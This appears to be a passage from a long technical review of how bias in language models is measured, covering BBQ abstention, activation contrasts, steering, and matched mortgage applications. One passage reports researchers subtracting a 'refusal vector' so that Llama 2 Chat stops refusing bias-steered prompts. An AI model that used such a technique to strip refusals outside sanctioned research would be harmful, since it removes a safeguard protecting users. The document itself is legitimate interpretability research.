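Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions*, use these probabilities to estimate what they call a latent prior over the three kinds of answer. For each question $i$ they take the log-probabilities $\ell$ of the options and form two differences, with "unknown" as the reference:

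$$y_i = (\ell_{S} - \ell_{U},\; \ell_{A} - \ell_{U}).$$

They then assume that

$$y_i = u + \delta_i + \text{noise},$$

where $u$ is a tendency shared by all questions in a category and $\delta_i$ is whatever evidence the question supplies. Ambiguous questions supply none, so they treat $\delta_i$ as constant across the options and it drops out. The noise is normal with variance $\sigma^2$, and $u$ itself has a normal prior centred on zero with precision $\tau$. They find the most probable $u$ numerically and convert it into three probabilities that add up to 1.

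In this simplified case one can also solve for the estimate by hand. For $m$ questions, it is

$$\hat u = \frac{1}{m + \tau\sigma^2} \sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i,$$

which is almost the plain average of the log-ratios once $m$ is large. The "latent prior" is therefore a summary of output probabilities and involves no activations. Cheng and colleagues say as much: they do not claim that the model stores such an object or reasons in a Bayesian way.

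To check the method on a task with no social content, researchers gave Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B random strings of letters and asked how many places a cipher had shifted the alphabet. Because the strings were random, all 26 answers had equal support. All three models were still biased towards some shifts, and Gemma 3 4B was clearly biased towards one in particular, so a preference without evidence need not come from a social stereotype.

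On six BBQ categories, similar bias scores came from different behaviour. Gemma 3 4B had similar positive scores for disability and religion. For disability, it gave little probability to "unknown" and substantial probability to both people. For religion, it gave most of the probability to "unknown", and the score came from an uneven split of the rest between the two people. Gemma 3 1B often gave the two people comparable probabilities without a majority for "unknown", so its score was moderate even though it readily guessed.

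Credible intervals shrink as the number of questions grows, even if the results differ from question to question. The narrow intervals that Cheng and colleagues take as a sign of stable priors could therefore occur alongside large differences between questions. If a model strongly favoured the stereotype on half the templates in a category and opposed it just as strongly on the other half, the result would be a precise estimate of no preference. The three models are also small, and the results may not carry over to larger ones.

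A model's probabilities measure its preference better than its answers do. BBQ counts answers because they are the better measure of harm, at least in this format.

### What instruction tuning changes

Jeong and colleagues provide the broadest evidence that models now look fair on BBQ largely because they abstain. Their method, Bias Similarity Measurement, compares models by accuracy, bias scores, answer distributions, how often named answers change to "unknown", and activation similarity. The most informative comparisons are between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, because tuning is the main difference between them.

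On the 2,836 ambiguous gender questions, tuning changed 2,074 of Gemma 2 9B's answers from naming someone to "unknown". The tuned model kept 0.4 per cent of the base model's stereotyped answers and 1.1 per cent of those against the stereotype. Tuning had changed whether the model guessed, and left almost no guesses that could show a preference. For Llama 2 7B, only 317 answers became "unknown", and the tuned model kept more than half of the stereotyped answers and more than half of those against the stereotype.

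More abstention did not always lower the score. In Llama 3.2 3B, tuning changed 356 of the 600 answers to religion questions to "unknown", but the ambiguous score, on a scale from −100 to 100, rose from 5.8 to 17.9. Jeong and colleagues attribute such rises to tuning removing more answers that went against the stereotype than answers that fitted it. Their counts support this for gender, where tuning removed 758 answers against the stereotype and 685 that fitted it, but not for religion, where it removed 160 and 196.

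The ambiguous scores that Jeong and colleagues report may not be a separate measurement from their disambiguated scores. The two scores have the same sign, or are both zero, in every category and for every model, whereas those from Li and colleagues have opposite signs in four of eleven categories before steering. Jeong and colleagues may have followed BBQ's notation literally and multiplied the disambiguated score by the error rate to get the ambiguous one. If so, the counts of changed answers are safer evidence than the ambiguous scores.

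Jeong and colleagues also tested most of the models on UnQover, a set of about a million questions with two options and no "unknown" option. Tuned models that had abstained on BBQ showed stereotyped preferences on UnQover, especially the smaller models. GPT-4o mini, for instance, often abstained on BBQ but leaned towards women on UnQover. They conclude that abstention conceals bias rather than resolving it. The result fits that conclusion, but the two sets contain different questions, which could account for some of the difference.

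*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) makes a closer comparison by removing the "unknown" option from ambiguous BBQ questions, but even this has drawbacks. Suppose a model gives 98 per cent probability to "unknown", 1.1 per cent to the girl and 0.9 per cent to the boy. If removing "unknown" left the ratio between the other two unchanged, greedy decoding would choose the girl every time, making a tiny lead look like a total preference. The ratio may also change, because the model is now processing a different prompt.

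Jeong and colleagues also claim that tuning mainly enforces abstention "rather than altering internal representations". They rely on centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two models arrange the same prompts in activation space. Matching layers of the base and tuned models scored between 0.94 and 0.99 out of a maximum of 1. High overall similarity doesn't rule out a change along the few directions that might matter for a stereotype, so their claim about behaviour is much better supported than their claim about internal representations.

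### When the option itself invites abstention

A model may choose "cannot be determined" because evidence is missing, or only because the option is there. Ling, Liu and colleagues tested this in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), using 1,000 logic questions whose answers were all either true or false. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite answered the questions with and without "Unknown" as a third option. Adding it cut accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose it 34.5 per cent of the time.

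Models abstained about as often when Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean"; the rate changed by at most 6.2 points. One response included the explanation that "Cerulean" would serve as a placeholder for uncertainty. When Ling and colleagues removed the third option and repeated the questions on which the models had abstained, the models got about 66 per cent right, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. When asked why they had abstained, the models' explanation was that the question was unanswerable in at least 94.6 per cent of cases.

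Some of this abstention probably did reflect real difficulty. Accuracy was only 66 per cent, and models abstained more on problems that needed more steps. They also chose "Unknown" far more often when it was the correct answer, so they were not choosing it blindly. Adding "Unknown" had little effect on four-option questions about science, medicine and other subjects. In the Gemma 4 family, instruction tuning raised abstention in the small models, but the gap between base and tuned versions was mostly gone at 26 and 31 billion parameters.

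None of these questions concerned social bias, but BBQ's questions have the same format, with two substantive options and one that lets the model abstain. A model that abstained just because the option was there would get every ambiguous question right. BBQ's ten wordings of "unknown" would not reveal this habit, because they all mean the same thing, and Ling and colleagues found no significant difference between synonyms. The disambiguated questions are a better test, since a model that abstains out of habit should also abstain when the text gives the answer.

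### Does abstention count as fairness?

On an ambiguous question, abstention deserves full credit as behaviour, because answering "cannot be determined" avoids both harms that BBQ targets, which are reinforcing a stereotype and applying it to a particular person. Abstaining also takes skill. *AbstentionBench*, a 2025 benchmark that covers unanswerable and underspecified questions across 20 datasets, found that the 20 frontier models it tested often failed to abstain when they should, and that fine-tuning for reasoning made them 24 per cent worse at it on average.

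Whether a model abstains when evidence is missing depends heavily on the answer format. *Knowing When to Abstain*, a 2026 study of medical multiple-choice questions, found that offering an explicit option to abstain increased abstention far more than altering the questions did. A user who asks for a short story or a hiring recommendation offers no such option, so a hidden preference could matter more in those cases.

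*When the Top Answer Decides* has the clearest case of a model abstaining on one test and showing a preference on another. A model labelled Jev named nobody in any of the 570 ambiguous gender questions, so its BBQ score for gender was zero. On StereoSet, where a model chooses between sentences and cannot decline, all six models in the study, including Jev, preferred the stereotyped sentence in 64 to 77 per cent of items. A model can therefore abstain on every ambiguous question in one test and still show stereotyped preferences in another. This does not prove that Jev would favour the boy on BBQ's maths question, because StereoSet uses different material.

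The more often a model correctly declines to name someone on ambiguous questions, the less its answers reveal about its preference. With an answer rate of 8 per cent, pplx named someone on only about 46 of the 570 questions, so its stereotyped share of 0.81 has a standard error of roughly 0.06 even if those answers are independent. Jev's answer rate leaves no answers to count, so only its probabilities or a different task could show which person it favours.

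## What does sorting activations by the model's answers pick up?

When a model still gives biased answers to some ambiguous questions, a researcher can compute an answer-sorted contrast. Under simple assumptions, one can work out which direction this contrast is, and in general it differs from the direction that makes the model give the biased answer.

### What a difference in means recovers

Suppose the activations $h$ at one layer and position vary across questions as a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $S$, which records how much each entry varies and how strongly each pair of entries varies together. The model gives the biased answer when the score $z = w \cdot h$ exceeds a threshold $t$, so $w$ is the readout direction. For a Gaussian, the average activation among questions with a given score is

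$$\mathbb{E}[h \mid z] = \mu + \frac{S w}{w^{\top} S w}\,(z - w \cdot \mu).$$

Averaging this over the questions above the threshold, doing the same for those below it, and subtracting gives

$$d_{\text{sorted}} = k\, S w, \qquad k = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z \mid z > t] - \mathbb{E}[z \mid z \le t]}{w^{\top} S w} > 0.$$

The contrast therefore points along $Sw$, not $w$. Take

$$w = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 3 & 16 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S w = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

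The answer depends only on the first feature, but the contrast is three times as large in the second. The second feature has a correlation of 0.75 with the first and four times its standard deviation, so sorting by the first also sorts by the second. The cosine between the contrast and the readout is only 0.32.

The two directions coincide if all entries vary equally and independently, but there is no reason to expect that of a language model. In principle, multiplying the contrast by the inverse of $S$ undoes the distortion and turns $(1, 3)$ back into $(1, 0)$. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard classification method, does this. But with 4,000 entries, the estimate of $S$ can be inverted only if there are more than 4,000 questions, and it needs many more to be accurate.

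Steering will not reveal the problem, because $w \cdot Sw$ is always positive, so a push along the contrast raises the biased answer's score. In the example, a push of length one raises the score by 0.32 and moves the unused feature by 0.95. A researcher would see more biased answers and might conclude that the whole direction caused them.

The unused feature could simply be the topic of the question. The BBQ results that Li and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-7B imply that, before any steering, the model gave biased answers to 67 per cent of ambiguous questions about physical appearance and 34 per cent of those about gender identity. If a researcher sorted 100 questions on each topic by the model's answers, appearance questions would make up about 66 per cent of the biased set and 33 per cent of the other. The contrast would then contain a third of the average activation difference between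 the two topics, even if nothing inside the model separated biased from unbiased answers within either topic. It would still predict answers better than chance, because the rate of biased answers differs between the topics.

### Preference and commitment

Ambiguous questions add another problem, because a model can avoid a biased answer by naming the other person or by naming nobody. Let $p$ be the model's preference for the stereotyped person over the other, and let $c$ be its commitment, meaning its tendency to name anyone at all. Give the three options the scores

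$$\ell_S = c + p, \qquad \ell_A = c - p, \qquad \ell_U = 0,$$

for the stereotyped person, the other person and "unknown". This is close to a distinction that Cheng and colleagues draw between directional bias and overconfidence, which they argue a single score cannot express.

Take four questions with the same preference, $p = 0.5$, and commitments of −2, −1, 1 and 2. The stereotyped option scores −1.5, −0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, so the model answers "unknown" twice and then gives two biased answers. If the activation is simply the pair $(p, c)$, the answer-sorted contrast is

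$$(0.5,\ 1.5) - (0.5,\ -1.5) = (0,\ 3).$$

The contrast picks up only commitment. The model prefers the stereotyped person equally on all four questions, so subtracting one mean from the other cancels that preference.

If we steer against this direction and lower $c$ by 3 on every question, all four answers become "unknown" and BBQ's ambiguous score falls from 0.5 to 0. The preference is still 0.5, so anyone who looked only at the score would wrongly report that the intervention had removed the bias.

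The result depends on which answers the biased ones are compared with. If we add two questions with $p = -0.5$ and commitments of 1 and 2, on which the model names the other person, the biased answers minus these two give $(1, 0)$, which is pure preference. The biased answers minus all four others give $(0.5, 1.5)$, a mixture of preference and commitment. Sorting answers into "biased" and "not biased" produces this mixture whenever the second set contains both kinds of answer.

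Sorting by answer can also make independent features look related. Suppose commitment is −1 or 1 and preference is 0.5 or 2, with all four combinations equally common. The model answers "unknown" only when commitment is low and preference is weak. Among the biased answers, those with low commitment have a preference of 2, while those with high commitment average 1.25. A researcher who studied only the biased answers would conclude that the model prefers the stereotyped person more strongly when it is less inclined to answer, even though the two features are unrelated across the full set of questions.

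### What published studies subtract

*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* is the closest match to the toy model because it compares biased with fair outputs. It re-expresses activations as features, only a few of which are active at a time, and clusters them into 270 groups called parcels. It then looks for differences between "normative" and "pathological" responses in parcel activity, in the connections between parcels, and at two more abstract levels. Intervening on parcels shifted outputs in the directions expected from their assigned functions, which is good evidence that the parcels play a causal role in the model. It does not show whether the parcels that distinguish biased from fair responses concern stereotypes or the decision to answer. The connection measure also uses activations recorded while the model writes its answer, so it may pick up the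 difference in wording between answers such as "the girl" and "cannot be determined".

Earlier work on steering usually supplied the answers instead of sorting activations by the model's own answers. *Investigating bias representations in LLMs via activation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes pairs of StereoSet prompts that differ in the answer letter at the end, which marks either the stereotyped option or the alternative. The activations for the two kinds of prompt separated fairly well in a plot, especially for gender and race, but the model may never produce such text itself.

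In *Investigating Bias Representations in Llama 2 Chat via Activation Steering* (2024), researchers added such vectors at every token position. The model refused to answer and called the prompt "offensive and discriminatory", although the researchers had expected more biased answers. To get past the refusals, they also subtracted a refusal vector. Subtracting that vector alone produced generic sentences and no extra bias, so the bias vector did have some effect on the answers. But its first effect was to make the model refuse, perhaps because Llama 2 Chat had learned to refuse when a text looked stereotyped.

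In the same study, steering towards racial bias also produced biased gender answers. This could reflect a shared representation of stereotypes, but the model already gave biased gender answers without steering, so the result is weak evidence of one.

Siddique and colleagues built their BBQ vectors for Mistral 7B Instruct from about 300 pairs of examples per axis. The examples in each pair differed only in the answer letter, and the positive example gave the less stereotyped answer. When that answer is "can't answer", the pair contrasts declining with naming someone. In one of their examples of successful steering, the model first answered "David Li" and, after steering, "Can't answer". The new answer does not show whether the model still favours David Li over the other person.

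A debiasing method can also use two contrasts at once. A classifier trained on labelled activations determines when to intervene, and a vector computed from pairs of prompts sets the direction of the change. The two may capture different things. In the toy model, a classifier trained to separate biased answers from "unknown" would respond to commitment, while a vector from pairs that name two people would change preference. The method could then intervene on questions where the model was confident but not biased.

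### Keeping only the cases that moved

A researcher can remove differences in topic by comparing each question with an altered copy. *Inside the Unfair Judge* does this for models that grade answers from 1 to 10. Each altered copy keeps the answer's content but adds an irrelevant cue, such as a note that 87 per cent of reviewers found the answer unhelpful. The study covers seven kinds of cue, nine benchmarks and seven judges, and examines the activations of three of the judges.

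To find a direction in the activations, the study keeps only pairs in which the grade moved more than two points the expected way. It calls this a case-control framing, after medical studies that start from patients who have a disease. Half of its methods average the activation differences over those pairs. The others train a classifier to separate unaltered inputs from the altered inputs whose activations lie furthest from the unaltered ones.

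Selecting by outcome affects paired differences too. Let $\Delta$ be the activation difference within a pair, with mean $\mu_\Delta$ and covariance $S_\Delta$. The earlier derivation gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta \mid \text{the grade fell enough}] = \mu_\Delta - k'\, S_\Delta w, \qquad k' > 0.$$

The first term is the cue's average effect, and the second comes from the selection. Suppose the grade depends only on the first of two features, and a cue shifts the second by 2 on average but has no average effect on the first. If the two shifts vary independently with variance 1, the grade falls by more than 2 in about 2.3 per cent of pairs. The mean difference over those pairs is roughly $(-2.4, 2)$. Steering along it would lower grades, and steering against it would raise them, although the cue has no average effect on grades.

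In the judge study, unfavourable cues lowered the grades from Llama-3.1-8B by 0.85 points on average, so selection can't be the whole explanation. Steering towards the bias direction reproduced the lower grades on unaltered inputs, and steering away from it brought the grades of altered inputs back up. Random directions of the same length had an effect at least ten times smaller. A direction for one kind of cue worked two to two and a half times better on that cue than a direction for another kind did, so the result is not just one general direction for low grades.

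The averaging methods agreed closely with each other, as did the classifiers, with cosines of at least 0.91 within each family. Cosines between the two families were only 0.55 to 0.65. The covariance derivation predicts some disagreement, since classifiers can correct for correlated features and plain averages do not. The two families also used partly different data, which may also have contributed.

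The study's prediction results are its most direct evidence on whether activation differences accompany differences in the model's answers. They are reported as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen case of one kind scores higher than a randomly chosen case of the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Activations distinguished altered from unaltered inputs with an AUC of about 0.97. Predicting whether the grade would fall was harder, and a simple linear predictor reached 0.82 on three benchmarks it had not seen, compared with 0.63 for a language model that read only the text.

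The activations therefore carried information about the outcome, but they reflected the cue more reliably than its effect. In a map of the activations at layer 25, most altered inputs formed a separate cluster, and position on the map had no visible relation to the grade. Some of the 0.82 may also come from recognising the kind of cue. Notes about dissatisfied reviewers lowered grades by 1.56 points on average, while changes of tone lowered them by only 0.07, so a predictor given only the kind of cue would beat chance.

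*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports similar evidence for seven biases induced by cues in the prompt. For each of five families of instruction-tuned models, it averaged the bias directions from all datasets but one and tested the resulting direction on the remaining dataset. Average AUCs ranged from 0.69 to 0.82, and the direction beat a random one in all 116 tests. On questions where the cue had flipped the model's answer, subtracting the direction restored the correct answer in some cases.

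Testing on a new dataset makes it unlikely that these directions captured only a topic. Both studies are therefore evidence that contrasts between biased and unbiased cases can be useful. But a question with a misleading hint can be compared with the same question without the hint, whereas a question involving a stereotype usually has no such obvious counterpart. For example, removing the girl from the maths question also removes the choice between her and the boy.

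### Steering on BBQ

Li and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how removing a stereotype contrast affects ambiguous answers. By their account, *Latent space bias directions in LLMs capture confidence, not fairness* (Buttigieg, Madigan and colleagues, 2026) showed that contrastive directions can encode confidence and make a model decline to answer. Li and colleagues build on this result by asking how it affects BBQ's scores.

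The experiments removed an option-text contrast between the two named people at every token position, and fitted and tested directions on different question templates. They covered five instruction-tuned models, but only the three Qwen2.5 models were tested on all eleven BBQ categories.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, layer 18, a strength of $\alpha = 8$ and 28,824 questions. The ambiguous score fell in all eleven categories, by 0.143 on average. The disambiguated score fell in eight categories, rose for age and religion, and stayed the same for disability, with an average fall of 0.020 across all eleven. A score can fall past zero, so a lower score is not always less biased. The disambiguated score moved closer to zero in only four categories and further from it in six.

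The smaller Qwen models do not show this gap. In the 3B model, the ambiguous score fell in ten of the eleven categories and the disambiguated score fell in all eleven. In the 1.5B model, each score fell in ten.

Disambiguated questions can also show whether steering makes a model abstain when it should answer. In six categories, Li and colleagues tested 250 questions of each type. Steering changed the answer to "unknown" on 23.1 per cent of ambiguous questions, where that answer is right, and on 20.8 per cent of disambiguated questions, where it is wrong. The two rates are close, so steering had not made the model better at noticing missing evidence.

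One disambiguated question asked which friend was a religious extremist. Before steering, the average log-probability per token was −0.85 for "The Muslim friend", −3.44 for "The Buddhist friend" and −18.23 for "Not known". After steering, the values were −10.24, −7.77 and −6.88. "Not known" moved from last to first, and the order of the two friends also reversed, so both the model's commitment to naming a friend and its preference between the two changed.

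Overall, 20.8 per cent of answers to disambiguated questions changed, but the rate varied widely between categories. Religion accounts for 208 of the 312 changed answers, and gender identity for another 82. Without religion, the rate would be 8.3 per cent. The size of the effect also depends on the sample. In the 250 ambiguous age questions, 4.4 per cent of answers changed to "unknown", but on the full set of age questions, at the same layer and strength, the share of "unknown" answers rose from 2.1 to 34.8 per cent.

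### How much of the drop is abstention?

BBQ's ambiguous score is the answer rate multiplied by a preference term, so one can calculate where the score would have ended up if only the answer rate had changed. For questions about socio-economic status, steering Qwen2.5-7B lowered the score from 0.373 to 0.020 and the answer rate from 0.892 to 0.542. With the preference unchanged, the score would have been

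$$0.373 \times \frac{0.542}{0.892} \approx 0.227.$$

The actual score was far lower, so the preference among answers that name someone must also have changed. That preference fell from 0.71 to 0.52, close to an even split. The table gives the same calculation for five of the categories.

| Category | Answer rate | Conditional preference | Score | Score if only the answer rate had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
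| Socio-economic status | 0.892 → 0.542 | 0.71 → 0.52 | 0.373 → 0.020 | 0.227 |
| Physical appearance | 0.915 → 0.815 | 0.73 → 0.54 | 0.420 → 0.071 | 0.374 |
| Age | 0.979 → 0.652 | 0.68 → 0.58 | 0.344 → 0.101 | 0.229 |
| Race and ethnicity | 0.907 → 0.900 | 0.54 → 0.51 | 0.076 → 0.017 | 0.075 |
| Religion | 0.845 → 0.485 | 0.54 → 0.57 | 0.075 → 0.072 | 0.043 |

In ten of the eleven categories, the score fell further than the change in answer rate alone would explain. On average across all eleven, that change accounts for about 0.042 of the 0.143 drop. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the apparent reduction in bias comes mainly from the answer rate. The exception is religion, where the model became much more cautious but slightly more stereotyped when it did name someone, so the score barely changed.

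The share of the drop attributed to abstention depends on the order of the calculation. For socio-economic status, abstention accounts for 0.146 of the 0.353 drop if the answer rate is changed first, but only about 0.013 if the preference is changed first, because the answer rate matters little once the preference is nearly even.

Changes in which questions the model still answers also affect the score. On one sample, the disambiguated score rose from 0.029 to 0.115 after steering. When Li and colleagues corrected for the changed mix of templates, it rose only to 0.068, so the changed mix accounted for more than half of the apparent deterioration.

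They also report that steering raised the preference on age questions, which seems to contradict the table. In the table, the share of stereotyped answers to ambiguous questions fell from 52.1 to 39.6 per cent, while the answer rate fell from 97.9 to 65.2 per cent. Among answers that name someone, the stereotyped share therefore rose from 53 to 61 per cent. But the BBQ score for the same questions implies that this share fell from 68 to 58 per cent.

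The two calculations must count different answers as stereotyped. A likely explanation is that the score reverses the count for questions such as "Who is good at maths?", as BBQ requires, while the other figure counts every answer that names the stereotyped person, whatever the question. If so, the second figure mixes the stereotype with a general tendency to name that person. Li and colleagues use this figure to separate abstention from preference, so that separation would have the same problem.

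### Is the contrast a confidence direction?

The three-option toy model does not predict that this steering would make the language model abstain. Li and colleagues subtract activations for answers naming one person from activations for answers naming another, which should cancel the commitment to naming someone and leave the preference between the two. Yet their contrast is almost at right angles to the readout direction for preference (average cosine −0.016, as reported earlier), and removing it made "unknown" more likely at every layer they tested.

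They conclude that the contrast is largely a confidence direction. As further evidence, they say that it is nearly parallel to a separately estimated "non-committal" axis, with a cosine between 0.997 and 0.999. But according to their appendix, those values compare the contrast before and after they projected out that axis. If the axis were nearly parallel to the contrast, projecting it out would have left almost nothing. A cosine of 0.997 means that the axis and the original contrast barely overlapped, with a cosine of at most about 0.08. The appendix also puts the cosine between the two directions at about zero in every layer. The geometry therefore doesn't support the claim that they are the same.

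The behavioural evidence is better. A direction fitted on age questions raised the share of "unknown" answers on religion questions by 26.6 percentage points, which is hard to explain if the direction concerned only stereotypes about age. Random directions changed almost nothing, but they are a weaker control than they seem, because removing a direction changes an activation only by its component along that direction. For a random direction in a few thousand dimensions, that component is typically about a sixtieth of the activation's length. A difference in means may capture far more, and removing it eight times over would then disturb the activation much more.

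The model's performance suggests that steering at this strength disturbed it heavily. In a comparison on Qwen2.5-7B, steering raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 11.6 to 101.3. Accuracy on a sample from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 54.5 to 42.5 per cent. Some of the extra "unknown" answers may therefore come from general damage to the model rather than from switching off a representation of confidence. In the 1.5B model, however, perplexity rose by only 15 per cent, and Li and colleagues still report a substantial change in preference.

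As an alternative, Li and colleagues steered with the readout direction for preference itself, a gradient direction without the part that moves the score of "unknown":

$$v \;\propto\; \big(I - \hat g_U \hat g_U^{\top}\big)\,(\bar g_A - \bar g_S).$$

Here $\bar g_S$ and $\bar g_A$ are the average gradients for the stereotyped person and the other person, and $\hat g_U$ is the average gradient for "unknown" scaled to length one. On held-out templates, removing the option-text contrast raised the share of "unknown" answers by 7.05 percentage points, while removing the gradient direction lowered it by 0.49. Accuracy on disambiguated questions was 48.3 per cent without steering, 45.8 per cent after removing the contrast and 49.3 per cent after removing the gradient direction. Perplexity rose only to 12.8.

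To test whether protecting "unknown" produced the advantage, Li and colleagues constrained one of the other gradients instead, and then used no constraint. On age questions at layer 18, all versions lowered the share of "unknown" by 0.9 points and had similar effects on preference. The advantage came from using gradients, and the constraint was not needed.

Li and colleagues also report that, averaged across categories, the gradient direction changed preference four times as much as the contrast, −0.016 compared with −0.004. But the contrast's average combines large changes in opposite directions, from −0.160 for disability to +0.283 for socio-economic status. Ignoring sign, the contrast changed preference by 0.098 on average and the gradient direction by 0.029. The gradient direction is more predictable and does less damage, but it is also a weaker intervention, which may explain part of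 its smaller effect on the answer rate.

### How general is the effect?

Llama-3.2-3B shows the opposite pattern from Qwen2.5-7B. In all six categories that Li and colleagues tested, steering lowered the disambiguated score and left the ambiguous score unchanged. They describe this as a genuine change in preference without an effect on the answer rate. That overstates the result, because if the answer rate is constant, the ambiguous score can stay the same only if the preference on ambiguous questions does too. The preference changed only on questions whose text gives the answer. In one category the disambiguated score went from +0.083 to −0.381. A model that reads the text correctly scores zero, so steering had made this model err against the stereotype in that category.

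Abstention was also a minor factor in most of the settings they tried. Across 99 combinations of category, layer, strength and method, it accounted for a median of 4 per cent of the change in the share of stereotyped answers, though it accounted for more than half in 17 per cent of the combinations and more than the entire change in 11 per cent. These figures are approximate because they use the count that seems not to reverse for positively worded questions. Li and colleagues call the Qwen2.5-7B experiment a stress test, not a typical case. However, the combinations that lowered the BBQ score most also tended to raise abstention most, with a rank correlation of 0.64, so a researcher who picks the setting with the best score is likely to pick one in which abstention matters.

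StereoSet showed no comparable effect. Its third option is an unrelated sentence, which a model has no reason to choose when it is unsure. Steering changed the rate at which four models preferred a meaningful sentence to the unrelated one by at most 1.6 percentage points. The problem seems to occur only when one of the options lets the model decline to answer.

Even on BBQ, the effect of steering depends on how one turns probabilities into an answer. On a sample of 600 questions, the same steering raised the share of "unknown" answers by 20.2 percentage points when Li and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities of each option's tokens, and by 2.1 points when they summed them. When they used only the first token, the share fell by 0.5 points. In further tests, the effect persisted with summed scores in five of six categories.

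## Do even answers go with even representations?

Several studies have looked for differences in how a model represents groups when its answers are even. They use matched cases that differ only in a detail that signals the group, then compare both the model's activations and its answers across the cases.

### Matched mortgage applications

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a preliminary draft by Jagdish Tripathy and Marcus Buckmann, applies this design to 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The two applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one applicant had a name associated with Black people and the other a name associated with White people. Gemma-3-12B, an instruction-tuned model from Google, had to approve or deny each application. Tripathy and Buckmann blocked every token except the two answer letters, so the model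 could not abstain.

The model approved 409 of the applications with White-associated names (27.27 per cent) and 407 of those with Black-associated names (27.13 per cent). The decisions differed in 22 pairs. The model approved only the application with the White-associated name in 12 of these pairs and only the one with the Black-associated name in the other 10. McNemar's test, which compares such mismatched pairs, gave a p-value of 0.83.

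A high p-value alone doesn't prove that two rates are equal, because a small study can miss a real gap. Here the pairing gives the difference a standard error of only about $\sqrt{22}/1500$, or 0.31 percentage points, so the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly −0.5 to +0.75 points. The gap between the logits for "approve" and "deny" did not differ meaningfully between the groups either, so the decisions did not come out even merely because a shift was too small to cross the threshold. Approvals rose with credit score, so the model was using the applications.

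Tripathy and Buckmann took the activations at the last position of each prompt and averaged the difference between the two applications in a pair. The length of this mean difference grew from close to 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last layer, then fell to about 8 in the last. They conclude that the model amplifies a racial signal and then suppresses it just before answering.

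Neither the growth nor the fall is strong evidence for that account. The mean difference started growing at layer 24 and peaked at layer 46, but at both layers it was about 1 per cent of the size of an individual activation. Activations usually get larger with depth, and the difference seems to have grown in proportion.

The fall in the last layer may come from rescaling. The study used Hugging Face's Transformers library, which normally returns the last layer's activation after a final normalisation step, and that step would shrink the difference along with everything else. The cosine between paired activations was close to 1 in the other layers but dipped in the last, whereas one would expect it to rise if the model were erasing the difference. A difference that does not affect the readout also would not have to shrink.

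As a placebo test, Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the comparison with two names from the same racial group. The mean difference was much smaller, even relative to the size of the activations, so changing the name is not enough to produce the original result. But when both names come from the same pool, their differences largely cancel in the average anyway. A harder test would compare two fixed sets of names that differ in something other than race, such as the typical age of people with those names.

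They also looked for features related to race using sparse autoencoders, which re-express an activation as a small number of active features. The features that differed most between the paired applications had no evident connection to race. The researchers suggest that the information is spread over many features or that their autoencoders were too small. The mean difference could also be mainly about something other than race.

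None of these doubts affects the basic finding that the activations differed systematically between the two sets of names while the decisions were even. Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. It is unclear whether instruction tuning produced this pattern, because the Gemma model without instruction tuning approved every application regardless of credit risk and so provides no useful baseline.

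### Could the difference change a decision?

Tripathy and Buckmann tested this by steering, which adds a multiple $\alpha$ of the mean difference $\mu$ to the activation at one layer. A positive $\alpha$ moves an application's activation towards the average for Black-associated names. In a random sample of 100 pairs, the model had approved 32 applications with White-associated names. Steering with $\alpha = 40$ at layers 18 to 24 turned almost all of these approvals into denials. Steering in early or late layers had little effect.

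On average, replacing a White-associated name with a Black-associated one corresponds to a steering strength of $\alpha = 1$. The 1,500 pairs had in effect already tested that strength, and the approval rates stayed level. The steering experiment used strengths from 5 to 40. Since $\mu$ is about 1 per cent as long as an activation, the largest steering vector was about 40 per cent as long as the activation. The experiment therefore suggests that the direction can affect decisions, but not that it does so at the size a change of name produces. Tripathy and Buckmann describe no comparison with random directions of the same length, so it is also hard to tell how much of the effect is specific to this direction.

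They found that steering was much less effective at turning denials into approvals, and they interpret this asymmetry as a racial bias. But the model denied 73 per cent of all applications, so it may default to "deny" when something disturbs it. Comparing approved White-associated applications with denied Black-associated ones changes both the race and the starting decision. The approved White-associated applications should instead be compared with approved Black-associated ones steered towards the White average. They claim in the introduction that the effect is weaker for these, but in the results section they describe the denied Black-associated applications twice and never clearly report the approved ones.

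Tripathy and Buckmann also took the mean differences from layers 40 to 46 and added them at layer 24. With the vector from layer 46, a strength of only 10 reversed all 32 approvals. They conclude that the late-layer difference is a signal relevant to the decision, not accumulated noise. But the vector from layer 46 is also longer than the one from layer 24. If it were ten times as long, a strength of 10 would push as hard as a strength of 100 with layer 24's own vector. The placebo vectors, from names within one racial group, reversed fewer decisions, but they were also shorter, so the same strength gave a weaker push. Tripathy and Buckmann do not describe equalising the lengths in either comparison.

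The steering results did not replicate as well as the even decisions did. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering worked in later layers and had its greatest effect on applications with Black-associated names, the opposite of Gemma. If both models had learned the same stereotype about creditworthiness, one would expect the effects to be in the same direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering did not reliably change decisions. At the layers sensitive to steering, the two permitted answers had a combined probability below one half, so without the restriction the model would mostly have written something else. Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that the model's size caused this. Another explanation is that steering this strong damages the model, which a forced choice between two letters would not reveal by itself.

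### Judgements of competence

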